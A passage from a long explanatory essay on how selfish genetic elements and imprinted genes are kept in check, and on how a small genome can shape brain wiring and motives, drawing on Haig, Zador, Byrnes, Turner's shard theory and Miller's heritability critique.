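| Share of a one-copy carrier's offspring that inherit the distorter | 58.7% | 67.4% |
| Offspring lost through the distorted trait, *c*<sub>trait</sub> | 8.0% | 22.8% |
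| Change in a rare distorter's frequency per generation | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Change in a rare suppressor's frequency per generation, once everyone has the distorter | −7.6% | +10.1% |
| Distortion in the long run | 0.2 | 0 |

At *k* = 0.2, the suppressor does more harm than it prevents, so it dies out and the distorter stays. At *k* = 0.4, the suppressor spreads. The distorter then has no transmission advantage in most of the bodies it enters, but its presence still triggers the harm caused by suppression, so it disappears and the trait returns to its best value. The outcome changes at a *k* of about 0.30.

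The weak distorter in this example still matters, because it permanently deprives every member of the population of 8 per cent of its offspring. In the model, lasting distortion is small only if suppression takes few offspring from its carriers. This condition matters even more once the distorter can evolve. Scott and West show that stronger distorters replace weaker ones until a further increase in strength would lose as many copies as it gains. With the values in the table, and if mutations change *k* in small steps, that point also lies at about 0.30. The distorter would then deprive its carriers of 14.9 per cent of their offspring, slightly less than they would lose by suppressing it, so it would persist. If suppression took 5 per cent of offspring instead, a suppressor would spread against any distorter stronger than about 0.15, and the distorter would pass that strength halfway to 0.30.

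Scott and West have reason to expect suppression to reduce an organism's fitness only slightly. In *Drosophila simulans*, a suppressor called *Nmy* destroys the RNA copies of a sex-ratio distorter before the cell can make protein from them, which should do the fly almost no harm. They also simulated 2,000 individuals over 20,000 generations and let both distortion and suppression vary. The distorters grew stronger, the suppressors followed, and the population then lost the distorters. Models of an X chromosome that biases the sex ratio, an imprinted gene for helping and a mobile bacterial gene gave the same pattern.

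Suppressors take time to appear, and new distorters may arise meanwhile, so Scott and West calculated the average distortion over long stretches of evolution. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average is *k* times the cabal's share of the genome divided by the commonwealth's share. Genes on the X chromosomes and in the mitochondria would gain if a woman had an excess of daughters. They make up about 4 per cent of her genes, so the average distortion of her sex ratio would be about a twenty-fourth of *k*. Simulations with many genes agreed with the formula when the cabal was small. When it approached half of the genome, several distorters were often present at once, and the result depended on the size of the genome and on whether the distorters reinforced or hindered one another.

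Studies of flies support the argument. Wild populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger sex-ratio distorters also have stronger suppression, and suppressors have evolved in laboratory populations that carried a distorting X. Crosses between species produce skewed sex ratios that neither parent species shows, because the hybrids inherit a distorter without its suppressor. A suppressor of another sex-ratio distorter spread throughout one natural population in about five generations.

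The model leaves out transposable elements and segregation distorters that gain an advantage without altering a trait, though both can harm the body. It also covers how organisms keep their adaptations but not how those adaptations arose. Scott and West allow that serious distortion can evolve, but argue that it is not the usual result. Within those limits, they give a good reason why animals that carry a lot of selfish DNA still behave as if they had one aim.

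### Imprinted genes

A minority of genes is easier to suppress when it is small and does obvious damage. Imprinting produces a milder disagreement, between the two copies of a single gene. Most genes act the same way whichever parent they came from, but an imprinted gene carries a chemical mark, set in the egg or sperm, that often leaves only one parent's copy active. The body erases these marks in its own eggs or sperm and sets new ones according to its sex. About 200 human genes are imprinted, according to *The contribution of imprinted genes to neurodevelopmental and neuropsychiatric disorders* (Isles, 2022), and many of them are active in the brain or placenta.

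Silencing a working copy of a gene looks wasteful, because the body then has no spare if the other copy is defective. The most widely accepted explanation is the kinship theory. Okasha (2020), in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, credits the biologist David Haig with its central step, connecting imprinting with kin selection. A child carries both of its copies of a gene, but its siblings may be more likely to carry one than the other.

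Suppose an infant can take extra units of milk, and each unit lowers the survival chances of its mother's next child by 8 percentage points. The first unit raises the infant's own chances by 11 points, the second by 10, the third by 9 and so on. The next child has a one in two chance of carrying the gene copy that the infant got from its mother. For that copy, each unit therefore means an average loss of 8 × ½ = 4 points through the next child. The copy benefits overall from every unit that raises the infant's chances by more than 4 points, which means the first seven.

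The copy from the infant's father has a one in two chance of being in the next child only if that child has the same father. If the probability of that is one half, the chance falls to one in four and the copy's expected loss falls to 2 points, so the copy gains from the first nine units. In general, if *b* is the benefit to the infant, *c* is the loss to the next child, and *p* is the probability that the next child has the same father, the maternal copy gains when *b* > *c*/2 and the paternal copy gains when *b* > *pc*/2. An unmarked gene has the same effect whichever parent it came from, so selection on it averages the two cases.

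| Gene copy in the infant | Chance that the next child carries it | Gains from units worth more than | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the mother | 1/2 | 4 points | 7 |
| From the father, if the next child surely has the same father | 1/2 | 4 points | 7 |
| From the father, if the same father is as likely as not | 1/4 | 2 points | 9 |
| From the father, if the next child surely has a different father | 0 | 0 points | 11 |
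| Unmarked, if the same father is as likely as not | 3/8 | 3 points | 8 |

Each of the mother's genes is as likely to be in one child as in the other, so her genes benefit only from the units of milk that help the infant more than they hurt the next child, which are the first three. Even the maternal copy in the infant benefits from more milk than that, because it is certainly in the infant and only possibly in the next child.

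This also explains why one copy falls silent. If a gene's product makes infants suckle harder, selection favours mutations that increase its expression when it comes from the father and reduce it when it comes from the mother. Once the maternal copy's expression reaches zero, the paternal copy alone sets the level. Faria, Varela and Gardner (2019), in *The social evolution of sleep*, call this principle "the loudest voice prevails". If the gene's product restrains suckling, the maternal copy stays active instead.

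A pair of mouse genes fits the prediction closely. *Igf2*, active only from the father's copy, makes a protein that stimulates growth in the womb. *Igf2r*, active only from the mother's copy, makes a protein that breaks down the *Igf2* protein. Mice without *Igf2* are small, and mice with a double dose are large. The philosopher David Spurrett points out in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* that the two genes' effects largely cancel out when both work normally. In primates, *Igf2r* is not imprinted.

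### Suckling, sleep and the next birth

The human evidence comes mainly from two rare disorders in which a child lacks one parent's copy of a cluster of imprinted genes on chromosome 15. Babies without the father's copy have Prader-Willi syndrome, and they suckle poorly and rarely wake to feed. When the mother's copy is missing, the child has Angelman syndrome and wakes often at night as an infant. Haig (2014), in *Interbirth intervals*, infers that genes from the father promote suckling and broken sleep, and genes from the mother restrain them.

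The inference is reasonable but uncertain. Angelman syndrome results mainly from the loss of one gene, *UBE3A*, and it also causes seizures, poor balance and little or no speech. Such severe effects on the brain might disrupt sleep whatever the gene evolved to do. The two syndromes' opposite effects on sleep are stronger evidence than either effect alone.

Haig connects infants' night waking with the timing of the next birth. A short gap between births raises the risk of death for both children, and frequent suckling delays the mother's return to fertility. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones and E. da Costa had proposed in 1987 that infants wake at night to delay the birth of a competing sibling. Haig's model compares how a longer gap affects the infant, the mother's other children and the relatives of each parent. In the model, the best gap for the infant's genes is longer than the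 best gap for the mother's genes.

The model includes two opposing effects on the infant's paternal copies. These copies are less likely than the maternal ones to be in the mother's later children, so they lose less when a longer gap between births means fewer later children. But a longer gap also gives the mother more time to change partners, which makes the next child less likely to carry these copies. Haig uses the two syndromes to decide which effect was larger in human evolution, and concludes that paternal copies favour longer gaps. Because he used them this way, the syndromes can't also be an independent test of that conclusion.

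The gap between births that suits the gene copy a child inherits from its father need not suit the mother's husband, because the copy is certainly in that child but the husband may not be the father. Colleagues misread Haig as saying that husbands want longer gaps than wives do.

Children's genes may even act from inside the mother. During pregnancy, some of the child's cells cross the placenta into the mother, where they can survive for decades. Haig conjectures that selection has shaped these cells to delay her next pregnancy, perhaps by interfering with later embryos in the womb. Researchers have found male cells more often in the blood of women who have lost a pregnancy than in the blood of matched women who have not. This fits the conjecture but does not show that the cells caused the loss.

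The kinship theory has more trouble explaining what happens to children with Prader-Willi syndrome after weaning. Their weak appetite becomes insatiable, and many become obese. If they lack genes that make a child demand more, they should keep demanding less. Haig and a colleague, Robert Wharton, replied that providing solid food takes less out of a mother than producing milk. On this view, the paternal genes suppress the appetite for solids, which keeps the child breastfeeding.

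Úbeda (2008), in *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care*, offers another answer: fathers provide more after weaning. Food from the father leaves less for his other children, who may have different mothers. Those children may carry the child's paternal gene copies but not its maternal ones, so the maternal copies now gain more from a large appetite. In Úbeda's model, this reversal can occur even if the father still gives less than the mother. Wolves show the required change in care. Fathers regurgitate food for their pups four times as often in the second half of the summer, after weaning, as in the first. For human hunter-gatherers, Úbeda knew of no figures comparing what fathers give before and after weaning. Both answers keep the theory consistent with symptoms that doctors had already described, but only by adding an assumption.

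### The coadaptation account

Some biologists think imprinting can evolve without conflict. According to the coadaptation theory of Jason Wolf and Reinmar Hager, a mother and her offspring work better together when they express the same allele. An infant can match its mother by silencing the copy it inherited from its father, which she may not share.

*Genomic Imprinting of Grb10* (Wilkins, 2014) discusses the first real attempt to test the idea. Michael Cowley and colleagues disabled the mouse gene *Grb10*. In the fetus, the active copy of this gene comes from the mother and limits growth. The gene also increases the milk supply in the mother's mammary glands. The team moved pups between mothers to separate the two effects. Pups without the working gene grew larger than normal, and normal pups whose mothers lacked it stayed small. When both mother and pups lacked it, the effects cancelled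 out and the pups reached normal size.

We would expect this balance between supply and demand under coadaptation. But Cowley's team switched the gene off completely, and ordinary mutations may not change its activity in pup and mother by matching amounts. If separate stretches of DNA control its activity in each, the balance could be a coincidence. Wilkins suggests looking at other species to find out whether the imprinting or the balance came first. In the tammar wallaby, *Grb10* appears not to be imprinted, but nobody knew what it did there.

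Both theories can be true of the same gene, and both predict that the mother's copy of *Grb10* should be the active one. But in other genes, such as *Igf2*, the mother's copy is silent. The kinship theory can explain this, which the theory about matching the mother can't easily do. The kinship theory also partly explains similar patterns in plants and insects, so it seems the better general explanation, though not necessarily for every gene.

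### How far the conflict reaches into the mind

W. D. Hamilton, whose rule for helping relatives underlies all of these calculations, thought that conflict among genes might explain why people agonise over decisions. He wrote of "the bitterness of a civil war" in the heart. The biologist Robert Trivers went further and held that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". In *Genetic conflict within the individual*, Trivers argues that people who deny conflict within families and societies overlook its large effects, and that the same may be true of conflict inside an individual. *How Genetic-Conflict Theory Can Inform Studies of Human Nature* similarly criticises psychologists for tending to assume that a person's genes all push behaviour the same way.

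Haig begins with the fact that some choices take effort. A computer built to maximise fitness would score the options and pick the highest. Haig considers three reasons why people find choosing harder. The struggle may be only apparent, it may reflect the limits of what selection can build, or parts of the mind may really be working towards different ends.

Spurrett accepts the genetics but argues that divided genes need not make a person inconsistent. Suppose that paternal copies of genes make a baby cry more and maternal copies make it cry less. The baby will still have one definite tendency to cry, just as two people who haggle over a carpet end up with one price. That tendency may not be the best one for the genome as a whole, but it can be steady. Spurrett also doubts that the genes build little agents in the brain to represent each parent's side. He does find it plausible that imprinted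 genes strengthen one or another of the systems that already divide the brain's work. For instance, if one system drove hunger and another restrained it, paternally expressed genes might strengthen the first and maternally expressed genes the second.

Some experiments show that a gene's parental origin affects the brain. Barry Keverne and colleagues made mouse embryos that mixed normal cells with cells whose genes all came from one parent. Cells with only paternal genes gathered in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and sleep, and cells with only maternal genes contributed heavily to the cortex. Trivers and his co-author Austin Burt admitted that the meaning of this pattern was "mostly obscure".

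In people, the clearest link is with mental illness. Isles describes a study of more than 28,000 people with schizophrenia and almost 150,000 controls. An extra copy of the imprinted region of chromosome 15 raised the risk of schizophrenia if it came from the mother, but not if it came from the father. This is good evidence that imprinted genes affect the mind. But we can infer little from it about ordinary motives, because an abnormal dose of a gene can cause illness whether or not the normal dose causes conflict.

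Salminen, Read and Crespi (2022), in *Do the diverse phenotypes of Prader-Willi syndrome reflect extremes of covariation*, looked for a milder form of the Prader-Willi pattern in 296 students. Unhappiness, bad sleep, emotional eating and several related traits tended to occur together, and one statistical factor accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation. But the team did not measure any genes, and unhappy people might sleep badly and overeat for many other reasons.

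Faria and colleagues have also extended the kinship argument to adults who stay awake to guard their group. If women usually leave the group they were born in and men stay, people are more closely related to their neighbours through their fathers than through their mothers. Gene copies inherited from the father then gain more from staying awake, while those inherited from the mother gain more from sleep. If men instead lose sleep in pursuit of mates, at the expense of male relatives, the prediction reverses. Faria and colleagues say that most of the data needed to test these predictions have yet to be collected.

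*Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* (Micheletti, Ruxton and Gardner, 2017) applies the same reasoning to young men's readiness to start wars and their bravery in them. In its model, both parents' genes favour more of each than the son's own genes do, because his relatives share the gains from risks he takes. The gene copies he inherits from his mother and father can also favour different levels of each. These models show that selection could have produced conflict among the genes behind adult motives, but it is not yet known whether it did. The evidence is weaker for infant feeding than for growth in the womb, and weaker still for adult motives.

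*The Paradox of the Organism*, a 2025 collection edited by Ågren and Patten, is about how a body with so many possible conflicts holds together. One question listed in Case Western Reserve University's *Medicine's J. Arvid Ågren examines how organisms persist with internal conflicts* is whether an organism is a cohesive agent or an ecosystem whose parts are in a continual arms race. One contributor argues that "conflict" between levels is a metaphor and that selfish parts, such as cancers, should count as separate from the organism, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Paradox of the Organism* (2025). That view fits a tumour, which the body would be better off without, but it fits imprinted genes less well, because a child needs both parents' contributions to develop normally and so neither set can count as separate.

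### Torn between genes, or at odds with all of them

Even if imprinted genes divide adult motives, they can explain only some of the ways a person might depart from "the goal of the genes". In the milk example, the infant's maternal copies do best if it takes seven units and its paternal copies do best if it takes nine. If it takes eight, both sets fall slightly short of their best outcome. An infant that stopped after two units would leave both sets worse off, so conflict between them could not explain its behaviour.

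In an example from Haig, an adult named Bob has a half-sister, Maddy, who shares only his mother, and he can give up one child of his own so that she has three more. Each gene copy he inherited from his mother has a one in two chance of being in Maddy, so these copies gain, on average, one and a half times what they lose. The copies from his father are not in Maddy, so they only lose. Unmarked genes have a one in four chance of being in her, so they also lose unless she has more than four extra children. If Bob feels torn about the choice, this conflict between his genes might be part of the reason.

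Now suppose that Bob makes the same sacrifice for an unrelated friend and gets nothing in return. His choice conflicts with the goals of all his genes, because maternal, paternal and unmarked copies all lose. The same is true of someone who, like Pinker, chooses to have no children, unless the choice helps relatives enough to make up for the loss.

Haig warns against confusing what people desire with what selection favours. For example, women often conceive again sooner than they would like. If selection shaped when fertility returns after a birth, Haig reasons, the gap women want is probably longer than the one that maximised their ancestors' fitness. A woman who wants to wait may feel no inner struggle, even though her wish may conflict with how selection shaped her body.

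## How a genome shapes motives it cannot spell out

Genes influence what people want by influencing how their brains grow. The human genome is far too small to hold a plan of the finished brain. The size of the shortfall helps show which motives genes could specify directly and which must depend on experience.

### The genome and the brain's wiring

Specifying one of DNA's four bases takes two bits, so the roughly three billion bases of the human genome can hold at most 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc.

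The brain's nerve cells, or neurons, connect to one another at synapses. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimated how many bits a complete list of these connections would take. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, reasoned as follows:

- The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10<sup>14</sup> synapses.
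- To name the neuron at the far end of a synapse is to pick one out of 10<sup>11</sup>, which takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits.
- The whole list therefore takes 10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if DNA did nothing except wire the brain. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his own figures yield. By the same calculation, the roundworm's genome can hold enough information to specify the wiring of its nervous system.

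| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | about 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Bits to name one target | 8.2 | 37 |
| Bits for the whole list | about 58,000 | 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Most the genome can hold, in bits | about 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Genome compared with list | about 3,500 times larger | about 600,000 times smaller |

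A worm's genome has ample room for a full wiring list, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

The human genome is still far too small to list the brain's connections under more generous assumptions. *Lost in translation* considers one bit per synapse, an implausibly low figure, and the total is still about 17,000 times too large. If each neuron could connect only to 10,000 neighbours, specifying each connection would take about 13 bits, and the list would be more than 200,000 times too long. The marbled lungfish's genome is over 40 times the size of ours, but it would still be too small for the full human list by a factor of about 15,000.

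Zador and his colleagues call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. They conclude that a mammal's genome contains rules for wiring a brain, since it can't contain a list of every connection. A short rule can produce a very large network. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" gives a grid of any size.

A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, while a million random digits take up a lot of space however one stores them. Similarly, the genome can't specify 10<sup>14</sup> connections arbitrarily, one at a time, but it can produce a great deal of orderly structure. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that experience must supply everything the list would have contained.

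### Why a small number of genes can matter a great deal

Genes work in combination, so their number does not show how much they contribute to what is distinctive about human minds. Humans have about as many protein-coding genes as the roundworm. Concluding from this that genes contribute little is a similar mistake, called the gene-count fallacy, which treats each gene as making one separate contribution.

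A neuron's properties depend on which of its genes are active. Ten genes that can each be on or off allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. Thirty-seven allow about 137 billion, more than the number of neurons in the brain. A few dozen genes would therefore be enough to give every neuron its own label, though real brains don't do this. Genes also act in many places at once. In a map of gene activity across 190 structures of the human brain, more than 80 per cent of genes were active in at least one structure.

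*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes the genome as a compact developmental program, whose rules generate connections that activity and experience then refine. A small change to such a program can have large effects on behaviour. Zador gives the example of closely related species of deer mice, which dig burrows that differ greatly in tunnel length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of the other, the pups still grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Differences in the mice's DNA lead to these different tunnels, even though the DNA contains nothing like a drawing of a tunnel.

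### Experiments with artificial genomes

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short description can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A large network performed a task, such as reading handwritten digits. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of any two units in the large network and calculated the strength of the connection between them. In the digit task, each label was a string of ten 0s and 1s, which the team compared to molecular tags on a neuron.

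In each round, the team briefly trained the large network on its task, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network was too small to reproduce them exactly, so it generated a simplified version, which became the large network's starting point in the next round. After 500 rounds on the digit task, they tested the large network on new images, using only the weights the small network had generated.

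| Task | Weights and other values in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10 per cent right on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, its accuracy fell to that level. Its accuracy therefore depended on which units had strong connections, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak ones.

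The method also worked for behaviour. A network that played the video game *BeamRider* kept almost all of its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. In another test, networks had to make a simulated cheetah run as fast as it could. Those that started with random weights often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back. Those that started from a description compressed only 4.9-fold made it run normally from the first attempt, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

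An artificial genome gave its network a head start, but the network then learned no faster than one that had reached the same level by training. A network that had inherited weights for reading digits learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started with random weights. In a larger network trained on photographs, the early layers, which pick out simple visual features, helped with learning to read house numbers, but the last two layers slowed that learning.

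The method is unrealistic as a model of evolution because it writes what the large network learns directly back into the artificial genome, whereas an animal's learning isn't written back into its DNA. The compression is also far less than 600,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks could be compressed much further, because the number of tags needed to tell neurons apart grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

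Later work has varied the design. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the artificial genome specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of an exact one, which is closer to real development because chance plays a part in both. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks out of repeated modules. One task was to track whether the last few digits in a sequence had an odd or even sum. A small network generated the connections between modules, and it hardly had to grow as the number of digits increased. When the modules were small, the resulting networks also withstood random damage better than networks whose connections the team had trained directly. Hamidi and colleagues used the same kind of gradient-based training as the earlier team, so their work doesn't show that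 natural selection would find such solutions.

The most useful result for understanding human motives is that fewer than 2,000 numbers were enough to build a network that could read digits it had never encountered. Limited space in the genome therefore can't by itself rule out innate recognition of a face or a snake. To find out what people do inherit, we have to look at how brains develop.

### What genes can specify

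Genes give growing neurons instructions that depend on local conditions. For example, an axon, the long fibre of a neuron, reaches its target by following chemical markers on other cells. Genes also determine which types of cell develop, and they can repeat the same small circuit many times, as they may do in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

In some circuits these instructions are precise enough to produce a reflex. People don't have to learn to get goosebumps when they are cold. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea and mice responding to a looming shape.

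Genes can also specify rewards, the signals that make an animal more likely to repeat what it just did. When an animal is undernourished, circuits near the base of its brain make it hungry, make food more rewarding, and lower its fertility and sensitivity to pain. Rewards can change with age, as sexual desire does at puberty. These rewards are for food, warmth, play or company rather than descendants, because a reward for having descendants would come too late to teach a young animal anything.

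Finally, genes can make some things easier to learn than others. Monkeys prefer faces to other things the first time they see a face. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and people have an area of cortex that responds selectively to faces. But each person has to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador describes the same pattern in the rat's sense of place. Rats have an innate tendency to map their surroundings, and a pup's brain begins to form a map the first time the pup explores outside the nest, but the map's content depends on where the pup goes.

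### From a moving shape to the idea of a spider

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed how these ingredients produce adult motives. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026) divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its output is of little use at first but improves with experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in detail, and these circuits trigger reflexes and send rewards and other training signals to the learning part.

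Byrnes argues that each part needs its own sensory processing. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird of prey. A mouse's visual cortex could learn to recognise that shape, but the neurons that do so might differ from mouse to mouse, so genes can't connect them to the circuit for running away. Genes can connect a detector in the superior colliculus, an older visual centre in the brainstem, because its layout is much the same in every mouse.

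This arrangement creates a puzzle about human fears and desires, which usually involve learned ideas. People can be afraid of a spider that they have only heard about. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes explains how an innate reaction could become attached to the idea of a spider:

1. A circuit in the brainstem responds to the skittering movement of something small. It also responds to centipedes, and it misses a venomous spider that is sitting still.
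2. The circuit sets off a reaction. The person feels jittery and turns towards the movement.
3. The same reflex forces the person's attention onto the scene. Someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift is now thinking about the spider, and so does not learn to be afraid of Taylor Swift.
4. Cells in and around the amygdala receive signals from the cortex. They adjust their connections until they can predict the brainstem's reaction from what the person is thinking.
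5. Their prediction can now set off the reaction without any spider in view. The person tenses up at the word "spider", at a cobweb or at the thought of a certain corner of the basement.

Genes supply the detector, the reaction and the means of learning. They contain nothing about basements.

Byrnes thinks social motives develop in a similar way. Some innate circuits respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and together they signal that another person is present. The brain then learns to produce the same signal when we merely think of somebody. Byrnes suggests that the signal briefly draws attention away from our own bodily feelings, so the steering part treats a feeling imagined in the cortex as the other person's. A friend's pleasure could become rewarding in this way, especially when the friend is pleased by thinking of us. This would help explain why a scientist longs for the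 respect of a colleague she admires, even though her hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague.

Byrnes says the innate detectors and learned predictions are "rock-solid" in his own mind. He is less sure of the role of attention and describes the social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best.

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" but describes some supporting evidence. In the mouse brain, a disproportionate share of cell types is found in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects genes to specify the most detail. This supports the theory only modestly, because regions that control hormones, temperature and breathing might need many cell types anyway. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant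 and drive mice to seek company. This shows that innate circuits can produce a social motive, but not how that motive becomes attached to ideas.

Songbirds provide better evidence on that point. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. During practice, the activity of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, depends on how closely each note matches the remembered song. Since the bird could not have inherited a memory of that particular song, it must have inherited a way of making it rewarding to match whatever song it memorises.

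### Turner's argument about learned concepts

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar view of the brain. He had been considering how engineers could make an AI value trees if they couldn't predict where in its network the concept of a tree would form. He realised the same problem arises for genes and human concepts.

People have to learn what death is, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from person to person. An inherited circuit could respond to those neurons only if their location were predictable before birth. Turner thinks it isn't, and infers that no inherited circuit becomes active exactly when a person thinks about death. If so, genes can't make people afraid of death by linking such a circuit to fear. He draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, other people's status, seeking power and cheating on a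 partner. He makes an exception for things that the senses deliver along fixed pathways, such as cute faces, which an innate detector connected to the eye could recognize.

People born blind care about others as much as anyone does, although their cortex develops a very different arrangement. Turner cites them against the proposal that concepts form in roughly the same arrangement in everyone, which would let a circuit find the concept of a person by its position relative to other concepts. A circuit that relied on the usual arrangement would miss its target in the brains of people born blind, so it probably isn't what makes people care about one another. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because nobody knows how a concept such as "person" is laid out in the cortex of either blind or sighted people. Turner put the chance that genes can reach several such concepts at under 4 per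 cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with another researcher, and then lowered it to 3.

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, made this argument part of shard theory. According to the theory, genes supply fairly crude reward circuits, and rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them. Over time a person develops many "shards", learned tendencies that each become active in certain situations. A child whose grandmother comforts and feeds him might develop one that draws him to her when he is upset. It might broaden into a concern for her happiness as he grows up, and this would not require any gene to encode the concept of a grandmother.

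Turner's critics have suggested ways for genes to pick out a learned concept that has no fixed location in the brain. A newly hatched chick follows whatever large thing moves about near it. This is nearly always a parent, and the chick soon learns to recognise that parent in particular. Similarly, an infant's brain might store the face it sees most often and attach affection to it. Such methods can go wrong, and chicks have become attached to humans and even to gliders. Turner replies that these methods all begin with something the senses detect, which he had already allowed, and that none of them picks out the abstract idea of a family.

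Other critics point out that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and fear long before the cortex evolved. As the cortex learns about the world, it also learns to predict what those circuits will do. Thinking of a stranger with a weapon can therefore make the heart race. This is close to Byrnes's account of spiders, and it suggests that part of the disagreement is about the word "directly". Turner denies only that genes influence what people come to value through inherited detectors for particular concepts, which leaves room for genes to influence values in other ways.

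He is probably right on that narrower point for most abstract concepts. But learned values need not vary at random. If nearly all infants have the same rewards and meet the same cues, nearly all of them may grow up with the same value. Even the fear of death may not need special wiring. A woman who loves her children, enjoys her work and dreads pain has good reasons to avoid dying as soon as she understands what death is.

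The argument also depends on how much of the cortex starts out unformed. If genes could wire up a simple concept before birth, as the artificial genomes did for digits, that concept would have a predictable location and genes could attach a value to it. Selection would need many generations in which the concept mattered, which is much easier to imagine for snakes than for debts.

### Miller's objection from heritability

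The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory later in 2022. He thought it revived the idea of the mind as a blank slate with a few innate rewards.

Miller objected that genes don't need to locate a trait to shape it. No process copies the design of a finished spine back into DNA. Genetic variants change how the spine grows, and selection favours those whose carriers do better. This correctly describes how adaptations evolve, but Turner's argument was about what genetic variants can build. Embryos reliably form a spine in the same place. If the neurons for "death" are in a different place in each person, a variant that connects them to fear may never arise for selection to favour.

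He had stronger evidence in the heritability of values, which is how much of the variation in people's values is associated with their genetic differences. Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while fraternal twins are only as closely related as other siblings. Suppose identical twins' scores on a questionnaire about tradition correlate at 0.50, and fraternal twins' scores at 0.25. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a heritability of 50 per cent. If the correlation for fraternal twins were 0.40 instead, heritability would be 20 per cent, and another 30 per cent of the variation would be due to the environment that twins share, such as their parents' views.

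Miller cites studies on a very large scale:

- A 2015 analysis combined twin studies of 17,804 traits, with more than 14 million pairs of twins in total. The average heritability was 49 per cent, and for most traits the shared family environment made little difference.
- An analysis of 134 studies put the heritability of the main personality traits at about 40 per cent. Miller counts these as partly a matter of values, since people who score high on openness, for example, value new experiences.
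- In animals, 476 estimates for behaviours such as exploring, fighting and caring for young had an average of 24 per cent.

He also reports mild to moderate heritability for political, religious and moral values. Genome-wide association studies support a genetic influence too, although the variants found so far leave most of the heritability unexplained. These studies typically link a trait to thousands of variants with tiny effects, which researchers add up into a single score.

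Shard theorists and others replied that heritability concerns differences between people and doesn't reveal how a trait develops. Genes cause humans to grow two feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people who lack a foot lost it in an accident or to disease. Likewise, if everyone inherited an equal fondness for their children, that fondness would add nothing to heritability.

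Heritability can also change when genes do not. Suppose that genetic differences and differences in experience each contribute one unit of variation to how much people value tradition. Heritability is then 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent. If schools and families became more alike, and experience contributed only a quarter of a unit, heritability would rise to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent, even though the genes had the same effect as before.

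A heritability figure also doesn't show how genes influence a value. A gene variant might, for example, make the company of strangers more rewarding. Its carriers would meet more kinds of people and, as a result, come to value tolerance. Identical twins both have the variant or both lack it, so they would tend to agree about tolerance. They would agree to the same extent if the variant had an equally strong effect by acting directly on the concept of tolerance. Twin studies would yield the same figure in both cases, but Turner's argument would exclude only the direct effect on the concept.

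Miller raised two further points that seemed to be evidence against a learned cortex. The first was that the heritability of many traits increases with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller thought shard theory implied that heritability should fall as experience accumulates. Byrnes replied that he would expect it to rise. Innate rewards that make authoritarian ideas appealing, for example, won't affect someone's politics until she encounters such ideas. Adults have encountered more ideas than children and have more freedom to choose among them.

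Miller also cites brain-imaging studies that find genetic influences on connections throughout the cortex. Byrnes accepts that genes influence the large-scale layout. He compares the cortex to an image-recognition network whose designer decides which layers connect before training, though the individual weights can still start random. Imaging shows the layout but not the individual synapses, so the results fit both views.

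A variant that changed only people's interest in power would be much better evidence for Miller's view. Known variants usually affect many traits at once, as we would expect if genes mainly adjust general rewards and biases. But this pattern is weak evidence for Turner's view, because height also depends on many genes and isn't learned.

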